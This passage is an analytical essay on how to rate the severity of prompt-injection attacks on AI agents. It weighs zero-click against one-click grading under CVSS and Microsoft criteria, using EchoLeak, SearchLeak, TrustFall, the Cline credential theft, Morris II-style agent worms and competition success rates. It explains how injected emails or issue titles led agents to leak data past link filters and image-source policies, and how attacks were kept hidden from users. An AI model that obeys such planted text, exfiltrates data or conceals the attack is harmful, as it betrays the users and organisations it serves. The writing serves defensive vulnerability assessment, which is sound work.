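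Counting also shows where the victim's part ends. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports an attack by researchers at the security company Varonis that began when the user clicked a link in an email. It needed nothing more from the user and kept running after the user closed the chat. The list of events is long, but the victim does only one of them, so this is a version C attack.

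Scorers can disagree about user interaction even when the victim has to click a link. SearchLeak, another Copilot attack from Varonis, started when the victim clicked a crafted link, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. Microsoft scored it as requiring user interaction, but NVD scored it as requiring none. NVD's score seems to conflict with the definition of user interaction in both versions of CVSS.

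Sometimes the grade depends on where the software runs. Adversa AI describes TrustFall, a flaw in four command-line coding agents that let a downloaded project start its own program with the developer's full privileges. It raises the same question about counting user actions, though it isn't strictly prompt injection. On a developer's computer, the program started only after the developer accepted a general prompt to trust the folder. In an automated pipeline, which builds and tests proposed code changes unattended, Claude Code never showed the prompt and the attack needed no human action. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, declined the report, saying that accepting the prompt was consent to the project's settings. That reasoning doesn't cover the pipeline, where nobody is present to consent. Under the CVSS configuration rule, an assessor would assume the pipeline and record no interaction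 for this agent.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-known attack labeled zero-click and the clearest example of the problem with version B. Aim Security found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the company's own account.

Copilot answers questions through retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, it searches their mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant material and gives the results to the model along with the question. Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them, and those emails become part of what Copilot searches.

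| Event | Who or what acted | Boundary that failed |
|---|---|---|
| An email containing instructions reached the employee's mailbox | Attacker | A classifier built to catch injected instructions let it through |
| The employee asked Copilot a question | Employee | None |
| Copilot retrieved the email as relevant to the question | Copilot | Text from outside joined the company's own data in one context |
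| Copilot wrote an answer with an image whose web address contained sensitive data | Copilot | A filter for outside links missed this one |
| The employee's browser tried to load the image, and the data reached the attacker | Browser and a Microsoft service | The page's list of approved image sources included a service that would pass the request on |

The employee never had to open the email, and Copilot could leave the email out of the sources it listed. In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the attack, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The attacker could get anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched with the employee's authority.

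Ravia calls the failure in the third event an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text leads the model to use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The other failures mattered too, since a working link filter or a stricter list of image sources would have stopped the data from leaving this way.

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss calls that very slow and attributes it partly to how new the problem was. Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April, but further security issues turned up in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install, and Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the attack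 against its customers.

#### How the researchers removed the clicks

Aim's researchers built the attack in stages that differed in what the employee had to do. In the first version, Copilot's answer contained a link, and the data left when the employee clicked it. The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads automatically, but the page's security policy blocked images from unknown sites. They found a way around the policy through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar SharePoint site. The last version used a Teams service and required neither the click nor the invitation.

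The first two working versions require Active user interaction under the CVSS 4.0 definitions. The researchers removed each step that a cautious employee might have refused. All the versions kept the employee's question to Copilot, because Copilot would not have retrieved the email without it.

#### The case for calling it zero-click

The argument for calling EchoLeak "zero-click" is that the attacker doesn't have to persuade the victim to do anything. Ravia contrasts it with earlier attacks in which the user had to point a chatbot at the malicious content. With EchoLeak, the employee could ask about any of various subjects and the assistant would still retrieve the email. According to Ravia, nothing users did and no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Goldman that it was the AI-agent equivalent of the zero-click attacks that take over mobile phones.

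It's also reasonable to regard asking Copilot questions as part of its normal operation. Reddy and Gujral assume only that the victim "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" during normal work. Most people whose employer pays for an assistant will do that, and the attacker can wait until they do. Similarly, we wouldn't usually count switching on a phone as user interaction, even though a remote attack on the phone requires it.

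The official scores support this reading. GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerability records, shows that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5, both under CVSS 3.1. They disagreed about the attack's impact, but both entered None for user interaction. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, marked the attack as automatable.

#### The case against

The plainest objection is that the attack couldn't have worked unless the employee did something. CVSS 3.1 reserves None for attacks that happen without interaction from any user, and a user initiated Copilot's search of the mailbox. The attacker chose when to send the email but couldn't control when, or whether, anyone would ask a question that retrieved it. Ravia acknowledges that retrieval depended on the question and describes work to make retrieval more likely. Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as needing no user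 interaction, but the employee's request is the second step in their five-step diagram.

Ravia usually writes, accurately, that the attack needed no *specific* user behaviour. That qualifier matters, but it soon disappeared. SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that the flaw could have let attackers take data "without any user interaction". Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) was worded more carefully, saying that EchoLeak "bypasses most user action".

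The accounts also differ on how the email reached the model. Ravia's technical report, which is the better evidence, and the case study both say that Copilot retrieved the email in response to a question. Goldman, explaining the attack as Gruss described it, writes that Copilot scans a user's emails in the background and follows the instructions when it reads them. If that were so, EchoLeak would be version A and there would be nothing to dispute.

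The two accounts also differ on what the employee has to ask. In Reddy and Gujral's diagram, the employee asks for sensitive information, which would make the trigger fairly narrow. Ravia describes questions on various topics, with the secrets coming from anything already in the context, including earlier messages. By Ravia's account, an employee could have set off the attack by asking about holiday leave.

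The argument that using Copilot is just normal operation is weaker under CVSS 4.0. FIRST grades an attack that plants malicious content on a popular web page as Passive, even though websites always have visitors and the attacker can simply wait. EchoLeak works the same way, because the attacker plants the material and the victim's ordinary use of a trusted service triggers it. Passive is therefore the best grade for EchoLeak, but its record in GCVE has only CVSS 3.1 scores, which have no Passive value. Neither Microsoft nor NVD explains in the record why it chose None. With only two values available, a rater may have thought it worse to group EchoLeak with attacks that depend on fooling someone than to ignore the victim's one routine question to Copilot.

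"Zero-click" is still a fair name for EchoLeak if it means that the victim did nothing in response to the attacker. Adversa AI's similar definition requires that the victim do nothing outside their normal workflow, and it explicitly allows a routine question. Its list stretches the term by including the desktop form of TrustFall, in which the developer accepts a prompt. An assessor can avoid arguing over the term by writing "the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and did not open the email", which also gives readers enough detail to apply any of the three schemes.

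### Agents that act without being asked

Much of this dispute would disappear if Copilot had read the email on its own, and newer agents increasingly work that way. These proactive agents decide when to help. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes them as using context to offer options and suggest next steps without a separate instruction each time.

Suppose the shop's assistant works as in version B, and its vendor releases an update that prepares a summary whenever new mail arrives. The stranger's email is the same, and the assistant makes the same mistake with the same authority, but the employee no longer has to ask for the summary, so version B has become version A. The grade moves from Required to None in CVSS 3.1, from Passive to None in CVSS 4.0, and from passive trigger to zero-click in 0DIN's scheme.

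A vendor can therefore make an old finding more severe by adding a feature that starts tasks without the user. Anyone rating a version B attack should check whether the product can start the same task on a schedule or when a message arrives, as agents built in Copilot Studio can. If an optional setting allows this, the configuration rule in CVSS points to a User Interaction value of None, even if most customers leave the setting off. A vendor that tolerated a version B flaw also has a reason to reopen the report before it ships such a feature.

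A proactive assistant that notices an email unprompted but must wait for an employee to press Approve is version D, and the press still counts as user interaction. Wang and colleagues studied a similar situation, in which a seller hides instructions in material about its own product, a user's agent reads them, and the user makes the final choice. They used GPT-5 as the agent and six language models as simulated users, in three test environments. For each combination of environment and simulated user, they ran 144 cases with the seller's instructions and the same 144 with neutral material.

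The instructions made the simulated users choose the seller's product more often in all 18 combinations. The average increase was 77.4 percentage points in one environment, 47.0 in another and 33.7 in the third. The seller knew nothing about the users, but the agent used what it knew about each of them to explain why the product suited them.

The study complicates the grade for version D, because active deception describes an attacker who must convince the victim, and in these tests the victim's own agent did that. However, real people may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, and the product in the tests always met the user's basic requirements, while a refund for a stranger who bought nothing would not.

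## Why an attack that needs no click is rated higher

An update that lets an agent read mail without being asked can make an old flaw more severe, even though each victim loses the same things as before. Microsoft's AI criteria don't explain why the victim's action should matter so much, but its older ratings partly explain it. Microsoft began considering whether the victim has to act in 2001, when it was worried about worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), and has kept that test in each set of criteria since.

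### From worms to AI agents

Microsoft began rating its security bulletins in October 2001, shortly after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its customers' systems. Attackers usually exploited flaws that Microsoft had patched long before, on systems where customers hadn't installed the patches. According to ITPro Today's *Microsoft Introduces Security Bulletin Severity Rating System* (2001), the ratings were meant to help customers choose which patches to apply. Microsoft estimated that only five of its roughly 100 bulletins from 2000 would have been rated Critical.

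Cherry (2002), in *Severity Level Changes*, compared the first severity definitions with their replacements. In 2001, a flaw in an ordinary user's computer was rated Critical if an attacker could use it to run code "without user action" or to gain extra privileges remotely. The definitions for servers didn't mention users, presumably because few people read email or browse the web on a server.

Critical, the top rating, soon became common. *At a stroke, MS cuts critical vuln reports* (Murphy, 2002) reports that almost half of the year's 60-odd advisories were rated Critical, and that customers had told Microsoft the ratings didn't identify the most serious problems. In November 2002, Microsoft added the Important tier and narrowed Critical to flaws that could let an internet worm spread without user action, such as opening an attachment. Most of the old Critical flaws would now be Important,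 including those that let an attacker steal or delete files. The Register's *Really critical hole in Microsoft Web software* reports that Microsoft rated a flaw Critical under the narrower definition one day after the change.

As a Microsoft security director, Jones explained the rule to customers in *Free Guide to Security Updates*. A Critical rating meant that malicious code might spread "without any user touching a key or mouse", which Jones called a clear, easy distinction.

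Threatpost (2010) asked several security researchers about Microsoft's severity ratings. Cesar Cerrudo pointed out that most of the flaws Microsoft then called Critical needed a user to visit a web page or open a document, and that no internet worms were spreading. Chris Wysopal argued that criminals who want to make money from a computer avoid worms because the network traffic exposes them. To show the effect of rating no-click attacks higher, he cited a pair of PowerPoint flaws that gave an attacker complete control of a computer. They scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, but Microsoft rated them Important rather than Critical.

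Microsoft revised its definition of Critical in December 2011, according to a repost of its page, Foetron's *Security Bulletin Severity Rating System bulletin ms13*. The rating now covers flaws that let an attacker run code without user interaction, such as those exploited by worms. It also covers "unavoidable common use scenarios" in which the user gets no warning or prompt, such as browsing to a web page or opening an email.

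The test later spread from attacks that run code to attacks that steal data. In its criteria for online services, Microsoft lists as a Critical example a web attack that steals a user's session tokens "with no victim interaction or actions required". When Microsoft (2023) extended the bug bar to AI, it graded a manipulated response by who would see it or rely on it. By November 2024, Microsoft was using the two sentences about clicks. The test, once used to identify potential worms like Code Red, now determines the rating of an attack that may steal one person's email and never copy itself.

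In its bug bar for Windows, Microsoft explains that the test is meant to separate fast-spreading attacks from those in which "because the user interacts, the attack is slowed down". Speed matters less for an attack that doesn't spread, so the rule for AI agents needs another justification.

### Fewer victims

When Microsoft introduced its ratings, it described them as an estimate of potential impact "in the context of millions of customers worldwide", ITPro Today reported. By that measure, an attack that needs a click is less severe because it reaches fewer people.

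Take some invented numbers. An attacker emails 10,000 people, 60% of them have an agent that reads the message, and the model obeys in 20% of those cases. If the attack needs no click, the number of victims is:

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 1,200

If each victim must also click something, and 10% do, it is:

1,200 × 0.1 = 120

Each of the 120 loses as much as each of the 1,200. If the attacks are otherwise alike, the ratio between the two totals is the click rate, whatever the other figures are. The case for giving the attack that needs a click a lower rating therefore depends heavily on how often people click, and the difference between the totals shrinks as that rate rises.

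Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, measured this with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023 and recorded who clicked the link. The median click rate per campaign was 10%, but it varied widely across the ten emails used. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked the link in an email about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked the one in an email about vacation policy.

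*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports a similar average click rate, 12.47%, from older data. The data cover 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020, with 192,840 simulated emails sent to 19,341 employees, about a fifth of them faculty.

Applied to the 1,200 people whose agents would obey, these rates give:

| Click rate | Source of the rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | Least effective email, Ho and colleagues | 22 |
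| 10% | Median campaign, Ho and colleagues | 120 |
| 12.5% | All campaigns, *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 150 |
| 30.8% | Most effective email, Ho and colleagues | 370 |
| 100% | No click needed | 1,200 |

Requiring a click therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of anywhere from about three to more than fifty, but Microsoft's criteria don't distinguish between these cases.

Repeated attempts narrow the gap between attacks that need a click and those that don't. Over the eight months, 56% of the medical centre's employees clicked at least once. An attacker with time to try several different emails can expect far more than 10% of recipients to click eventually, although an attacker who needs no click can also try again.

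The argument is weakest when one victim is enough. Suppose that 500 employees of one company can all reach the same customer database through their agents. With the invented figures, each has a 12% chance of falling victim to the zero-click attack and a 1.2% chance if a click is needed. The chance that the click-required attack catches at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 0.012)^500 ≈ 99.8%

The zero-click attack's chance of success is practically 100%. The calculation treats the employees as independent, which probably overstates the attacker's chances, because they all use the same model and a refusal for one makes refusals for the others more likely. Even so, requiring a click protects a database that hundreds of people can open much less than it protects one person's mailbox.

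### Automation and CISA's question

An attacker can write a program that finds addresses and sends emails, but the program can't make the recipient click. CISA considers a similar problem in its own guide to prioritising vulnerabilities. CISA (2022) uses a decision tree, called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), to advise how soon an organisation should fix a flaw. One branch depends on whether attackers can reliably automate four steps:

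1. Reconnaissance, which means finding vulnerable targets.
2. Weaponization, which means preparing an attack that works on them.
3. Delivery, which means getting the attack to the target.
4. Exploitation, which means making it take effect.

If they can, the flaw is "Automatable". One effective barrier at any step makes the answer No. The guide suggests that asking what prevents the flaw from being "wormable" is another way to reach the same answer. *Automatable (SSVC)*, from the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, records that an earlier version called this property Virulence and offered the answers Slow and Rapid. That is very close to Microsoft's concern about speed. CVSS also has an Automatable metric, which CERT/CC intends to be interchangeable with this one.

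Whether a flaw is Automatable can change CISA's advice. Suppose a flaw gives an attacker total control, could do serious harm to important services, and has no known exploitation or public demonstration. If it isn't Automatable, CISA's tree gives "Track*", meaning watch it closely and fix it on the standard timetable. If it is, the tree gives "Attend", meaning involve supervisors and fix it sooner. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* includes the same question in another CISA tree.

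Neither CISA nor CERT/CC lists a click among its examples of barriers. CISA's published answers for Microsoft 365 Copilot suggest that it may count as one:

- GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the record for EchoLeak, has no user interaction and a Yes from CISA.
- GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for CVE-2026-26133, has required interaction and a No.
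- GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), for CVE-2026-42827, has a Yes, although Microsoft entered required interaction and NVD entered none.

CERT/CC expects a Yes for flaws that allow command injection, and all three records describe a form of it. The required interaction is therefore a plausible reason for the No, though CISA doesn't explain its answers. The last record is harder to interpret, because CISA may have agreed with NVD about what the user had to do, or it may have decided that the user's part didn't prevent automation.

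One strength of CISA's question is that it allows for that second possibility. The EchoLeak attack needed a question from the employee, but a program could send the emails and wait for one. The same is true in the refund example, when an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. An assessor who can't decide whether such a request counts as "user interaction" may find it easier to decide whether it would stop an automated attack.

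Some of the other barriers to automation are getting weaker. One reason CERT/CC gives for a No is that preparing the attack may need "human direction for each target". *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental worm that used a language model to choose an attack for each machine it found on a test network. In seven days without human help, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4. The worm spread through ordinary software flaws, so these results don't measure how often prompt injection works, but they show that software can now do some of the tailoring that once needed a person. If attackers automate the rest of their work, the victim's click will be one of the few human steps left.

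### The Cline compromise

In February 2026, an attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant, showed how far harm can spread from an agent that nobody has to trigger. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the project had set up an agent on 21 December 2025 to sort the issues people posted on its GitHub page. The agent used Anthropic's Claude, could run commands, and read every new issue, no matter who posted it.

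Two trust boundaries failed. First, a stranger could get the model to follow instructions by putting them in an issue's title. Second, the agent had little access and couldn't change Cline's code, but it shared stored build files with the process that published new releases, and an attacker could use those files to reach the publishing credentials.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline introduces the issue-handling agent |
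| 1 January 2026 | Researcher Adnan Khan reports the flaw |
| 9 February | Khan publishes it, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |

Cline had tried to replace its credentials on 9 February but deleted the wrong one, leaving an exposed credential active. The altered version stayed available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the computers of people who hadn't asked for it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. It also quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who judged the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. Cline found no theft of user data.

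The evidence that the prompt injection led to the credential theft comes largely from Khan, who had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository. In a statement reproduced in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan says another person found that demonstration and used it on Cline itself. Cline confirms that the attack route existed and that an outsider used the credential, but its post-mortem doesn't trace the theft step by step.

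The injection needed no action from Cline's staff, so it was a zero-click attack by any definition. Requiring a human step would not necessarily have helped much. If a maintainer had needed to ask the agent to sort each issue, they would probably have done so within a day or two, since sorting issues was the agent's job. Requiring a maintainer to click an outsider's link would have been a better obstacle.

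The case also shows that the expected-victims calculation leaves out people who can be harmed through an agent's access. One issue title, read by one agent, led to about 4,000 downloads because the credential gave access to everyone who installed the tool. When an agent holds a credential like that, the number of people who receive the attacker's message is a very poor guide to the number who could be harmed.

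### A chance to notice

If an attack needs a click, the person can decide not to click. Their employer can train them to spot such attacks, and their mail program can warn them. EchoLeak required no action that the employee could refuse, and the most they might have seen was a broken image.

People seem to make limited use of the opportunity. In the study by Ho and colleagues, employees who received training after clicking a simulated link had an average failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than that of a control group that received none. How recently an employee had completed the annual security course made no significant difference. The 90% who didn't click in a typical campaign didn't necessarily spot the trick, since some people don't get round to reading an email.

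This argument is stronger when applied to the organisation rather than the individual. Employees in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* could report a message as suspicious, and some did so even after clicking it. A single report may be enough for security staff to delete the message from every inbox, so people who would never have clicked can protect those who would, if they report it before many others click. A zero-click email may also look odd to anyone who opens it, but the attack can run before anyone does.

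A required click gives people a chance to notice the lure. Once the attacker's text reaches the model, one-click and no-click attacks are mostly the same, and people have little chance to notice what the agent does next. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* explains that a manipulated answer can still look reliable, which makes the problem harder to spot. The one-click Copilot attack from Varonis could continue even after the victim closed the chat.

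### Attacks that spread themselves

Microsoft originally made its rule because of attacks that spread by themselves, and researchers have shown that AI agents can be vulnerable to such attacks. In 2024, they built Morris II, a text-based worm that spread between email assistants in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how it worked. An assistant stored an incoming message and later retrieved it while writing another email. The model then copied the attacker's instructions into that email, along with private information from the victim's mailbox, and the recipient's assistant stored the email.

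The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The attack was "zero-click" in that recipients didn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but their assistants still had to store and retrieve the message automatically.

A click can do more to a worm than reduce its victims in proportion. A worm keeps growing only if each compromised assistant compromises, on average, more than one other. Suppose that an assistant sends 20 emails to people with similar assistants before someone cleans it up. The 20 is invented, and the one in five comes from the Morris II test:

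20 × 0.2 = 4 new victims per assistant

At that rate, the fifth round of infections alone would reach 1,024 assistants, if that many were left to infect. If recipients also had to click, and 10% did, each assistant would compromise an average of only 0.4 others, and the outbreak would die out after an average of fewer than two victims, counting the first. The best argument for the interaction test is that an obstacle as small as a click can reduce an epidemic to a few isolated incidents.

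The worm's growth still depends on the click rate. At the vacation-policy email's rate of 30.8%, each infected assistant would compromise about 1.2 others, so the worm would grow again, though slowly.

Researchers have since extended the idea in other laboratory demonstrations. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports a worm that spread between different agent frameworks without human involvement by leaving its text in files that agents read later. It spread in chains of up to three steps. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 36 incidents and demonstrations, includes AgentHopper, which spread between coding assistants through code repositories. Morris II showed that such a worm was feasible, though nobody released it on public email systems.

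Most of the attacks on agents described so far didn't copy themselves. The attacker's text can spread only through an agent that can write somewhere another vulnerable agent will read, such as an email, a shared file or a code repository. An assistant that can only search and answer its own user gives a worm far fewer ways to spread. Microsoft's AI criteria don't include the ability to spread, so a zero-click attack is Critical with or without it.

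### How much protection one click gives

The main objection to the rule is that a single click on a trusted domain is a weak barrier. Some links open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, and Microsoft warns that the assistant can process it immediately after the click. The usual advice is to check where a link leads before following it, but that doesn't help if the link leads to the real assistant. SearchLeak, which stole data from Copilot, also needed only one click on a crafted link.

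Phishing studies may therefore underestimate the danger. They measure how people respond to simulated phishing links, which often contain signs that a careful reader could notice. People would probably click more often on a link to the genuine address of a tool they use every day, though neither of the two studies tested this.

The click may also make the rest of the attack more reliable, because the attacker's text reaches the model as the user's own request. Suppose that the model then obeys 80% of the time instead of 20%, and that 30% of people click. With the other invented figures unchanged, the result is:

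10,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1,440 victims

That is more than the 1,200 in the zero-click version. The 80% is only an illustration, but it shows that an attack that needs a click doesn't always have fewer victims.

Microsoft's rules for Windows support the objection. Only "extensive" user interaction can lower a rating under those rules, and Microsoft excludes clicking through email links from that category. Typing a web address or clicking through a decision dialog counts as extensive. A Windows flaw that lets an attacker run code after one click on an emailed link can therefore be rated Critical, while a prompt injection that needs the same click is rated Important.

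One reply is that the two sets of criteria start from different kinds of harm. Microsoft moved file theft to Important in 2002, and its general definition still rates the compromise of user data as Important. On this view, the AI criteria leave data theft that requires a click at its long-standing rating and raise data theft that needs no click to Critical. This defence is fair for an assistant that can only read, but it is weaker for an agent that can run commands, like Cline's, because controlling such an agent can be nearly as useful to an attacker as running code on the machine.

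Assessors can also judge whether an attack needs a click much more consistently than they can judge how tempting a link is. If ratings depended on how tempting each link was, two assessors could easily rate the same flaw differently, which is the problem that led Microsoft to abandon DREAD. A lower rating also has limited consequences, since Microsoft says it prioritises Important flaws as well as Critical ones.

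These replies justify rating a zero-click attack higher when the attacker wants as many victims as possible, especially if the attack could spread. They don't justify it as well when the attacker wants one company's data and can send a convincing link to everyone with access to it. A company facing that kind of attacker has good reason to fix an Important flaw as quickly as a Critical one.

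## Allow for attacks that work only some of the time

A vendor's security team may rerun a reported prompt injection exactly as the researcher described it and fail to reproduce it. In the researcher's recording, the agent forwards invoices, but in the vendor's test it writes an ordinary summary. Both results can be genuine, and the team still has to decide how serious the finding is.

### Why the same text gives different results

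A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the host usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. One different token early on can change everything after it, including whether the model produces a tool call. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that an agent given the same task twice may therefore do different things.

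The text surrounding the attack also varies. An assistant retrieves different messages for a question about holiday leave than for one about budgets, and the attacker's email may influence it more in one set than in the other. The vendor may also have changed the model or a filter since the researcher's test. Rerunning an attack with identical surrounding text measures only the randomness in the model's responses, so an assessor also needs to vary what the user asks.

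Ordinary software is more predictable than a language model. If a website runs a visitor's text as a database command, it will normally do so every time, so one successful test is enough to confirm the flaw. Microsoft's AI criteria have no entry for an attack that succeeds in one run out of thirty. The closest older precedent is a race condition, a flaw that an attacker can exploit only when two operations happen in the right order, which may take many tries. Programmers can usually work out which order exposes the flaw, but nobody can yet predict in which runs an attack on a model will succeed.

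### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI companies and the British and US government AI institutes. The 464 participants attacked agents built on 13 models. Some agents used tools such as email, some wrote code, and some operated a computer through its screen.

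In each scenario, the agent had an innocent task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the participant wrote part of something the agent would read. Most attacks had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action. Another automated judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the reply had to score well on all of them. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the attack from the user.

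Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vendors have since released newer models, so these figures are most useful for understanding what such a rate measures.

Requiring the attack to stay hidden lowers the success rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about half of those. The 16% is the better figure for rating the refund attack, because the shop loses its money whether or not the assistant mentions the payment afterwards. But participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often don't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

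A bigger problem for an assessor is that the rate includes everyone's failed drafts, so it mostly measures how hard it was to find a text that worked. By the time a vendor receives a report, the researcher has already found one, and the assessor needs to know how often that text will work again.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the competition's successful attacks, and many failed on the same model they had worked on before. But attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models worked on them again at least half the time. A model can resist 99.5% of attempted attacks and still be quite reliably vulnerable to one of the remaining 0.5%, so a vendor can't dismiss a working attack by pointing to the model's good average.

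### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies publish test results for new models in system cards. Anthropic's recent results have improved rapidly but vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

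In May, according to VentureBeat, attacks on Opus 4.8's browser agent succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. By July, Opus 5 had withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covers.

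OpenAI reports the share of attacks that fail. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) covers the results OpenAI published in October, in which about 2.9% of attacks succeeded. This doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is more vulnerable than Opus 5, because the companies used different attacks, and a rate per attempt can't be compared with the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

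Even a zero needs some care. If 2.3% of all possible browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.023)^129 ≈ 0.05

The choice of attacks can matter far more than the sample size. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the strongest attack already in a public test suite, and the attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and British colleagues then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) reports a larger jump with an email assistant, from less than 1% for fixed attacks to 96.7% for attacks that adapted to the assistant.

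An average success rate can also differ from the rate for the harm that determines the severity rating. CAISI tried to make an agent do five different things, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the agent ran a malicious script more often than that and stole large amounts of data less often. An assessor rating a finding as data theft needs the success rate for data theft and can't infer it from a high rate for harmless emails.

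### What repetition does

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% per attempt, 20 attempts give:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, 20 attempts give about 10% and 100 attempts give about 39%.

If attempts are independent, a failure gives no information about whether the next attempt will succeed. Real attempts often aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for one, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks. The table compares these results, and similar ones from CAISI and VentureBeat, with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

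| Model tested | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five tasks | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100, probably because the single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against half of the targets and never against the other half. The average is still 5%, but after 20 attempts on each target the attacker has succeeded against only 44% of them, and more attempts can't raise that above 50%. A filter that recognises the attacker's wording has the same effect, because it will probably recognise it next time too.

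So an assessor who plugs an average into the formula will usually overestimate what repeating the same attack achieves. It's better to run the reported attack many times in one realistic setup, then do the same in others. If the attack works in 5% of runs in every setup, the 64% is a fair estimate. If it works often in some setups and never in others, the assessor should find out which setups customers have.

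Attackers who learn from their failures break the assumption in the other direction. They can change the text after each attempt, so later attempts have a better chance than the first. An attacker with an account on the same product can also practise there unseen and send the victim only the version that worked best, so the number of suspicious emails in the victim's inbox is weak evidence of how many attempts the attacker made.

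### How to rate an unreliable attack

One option is to require a minimum reproduction rate. OpenAI (2026) did this in March when it announced its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outside researchers for reporting ways people could misuse its products. A report that an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent qualifies only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

OpenAI doesn't explain the figure, but a threshold lets its staff confirm a report in a few runs and check a fix by seeing whether the rate falls. It also excludes reports of something a model did once and may never do again.

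The announcement doesn't specify how many runs are needed or how much the user's request may vary between them, and with few runs the result is partly luck. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of succeeding in at least five of ten runs. With 100 runs, the chance that it succeeds in at least half falls to about 3%. A researcher whose result is near the threshold should report the number of runs along with the percentage, and a vendor shouldn't reject a report after two or three failed runs.

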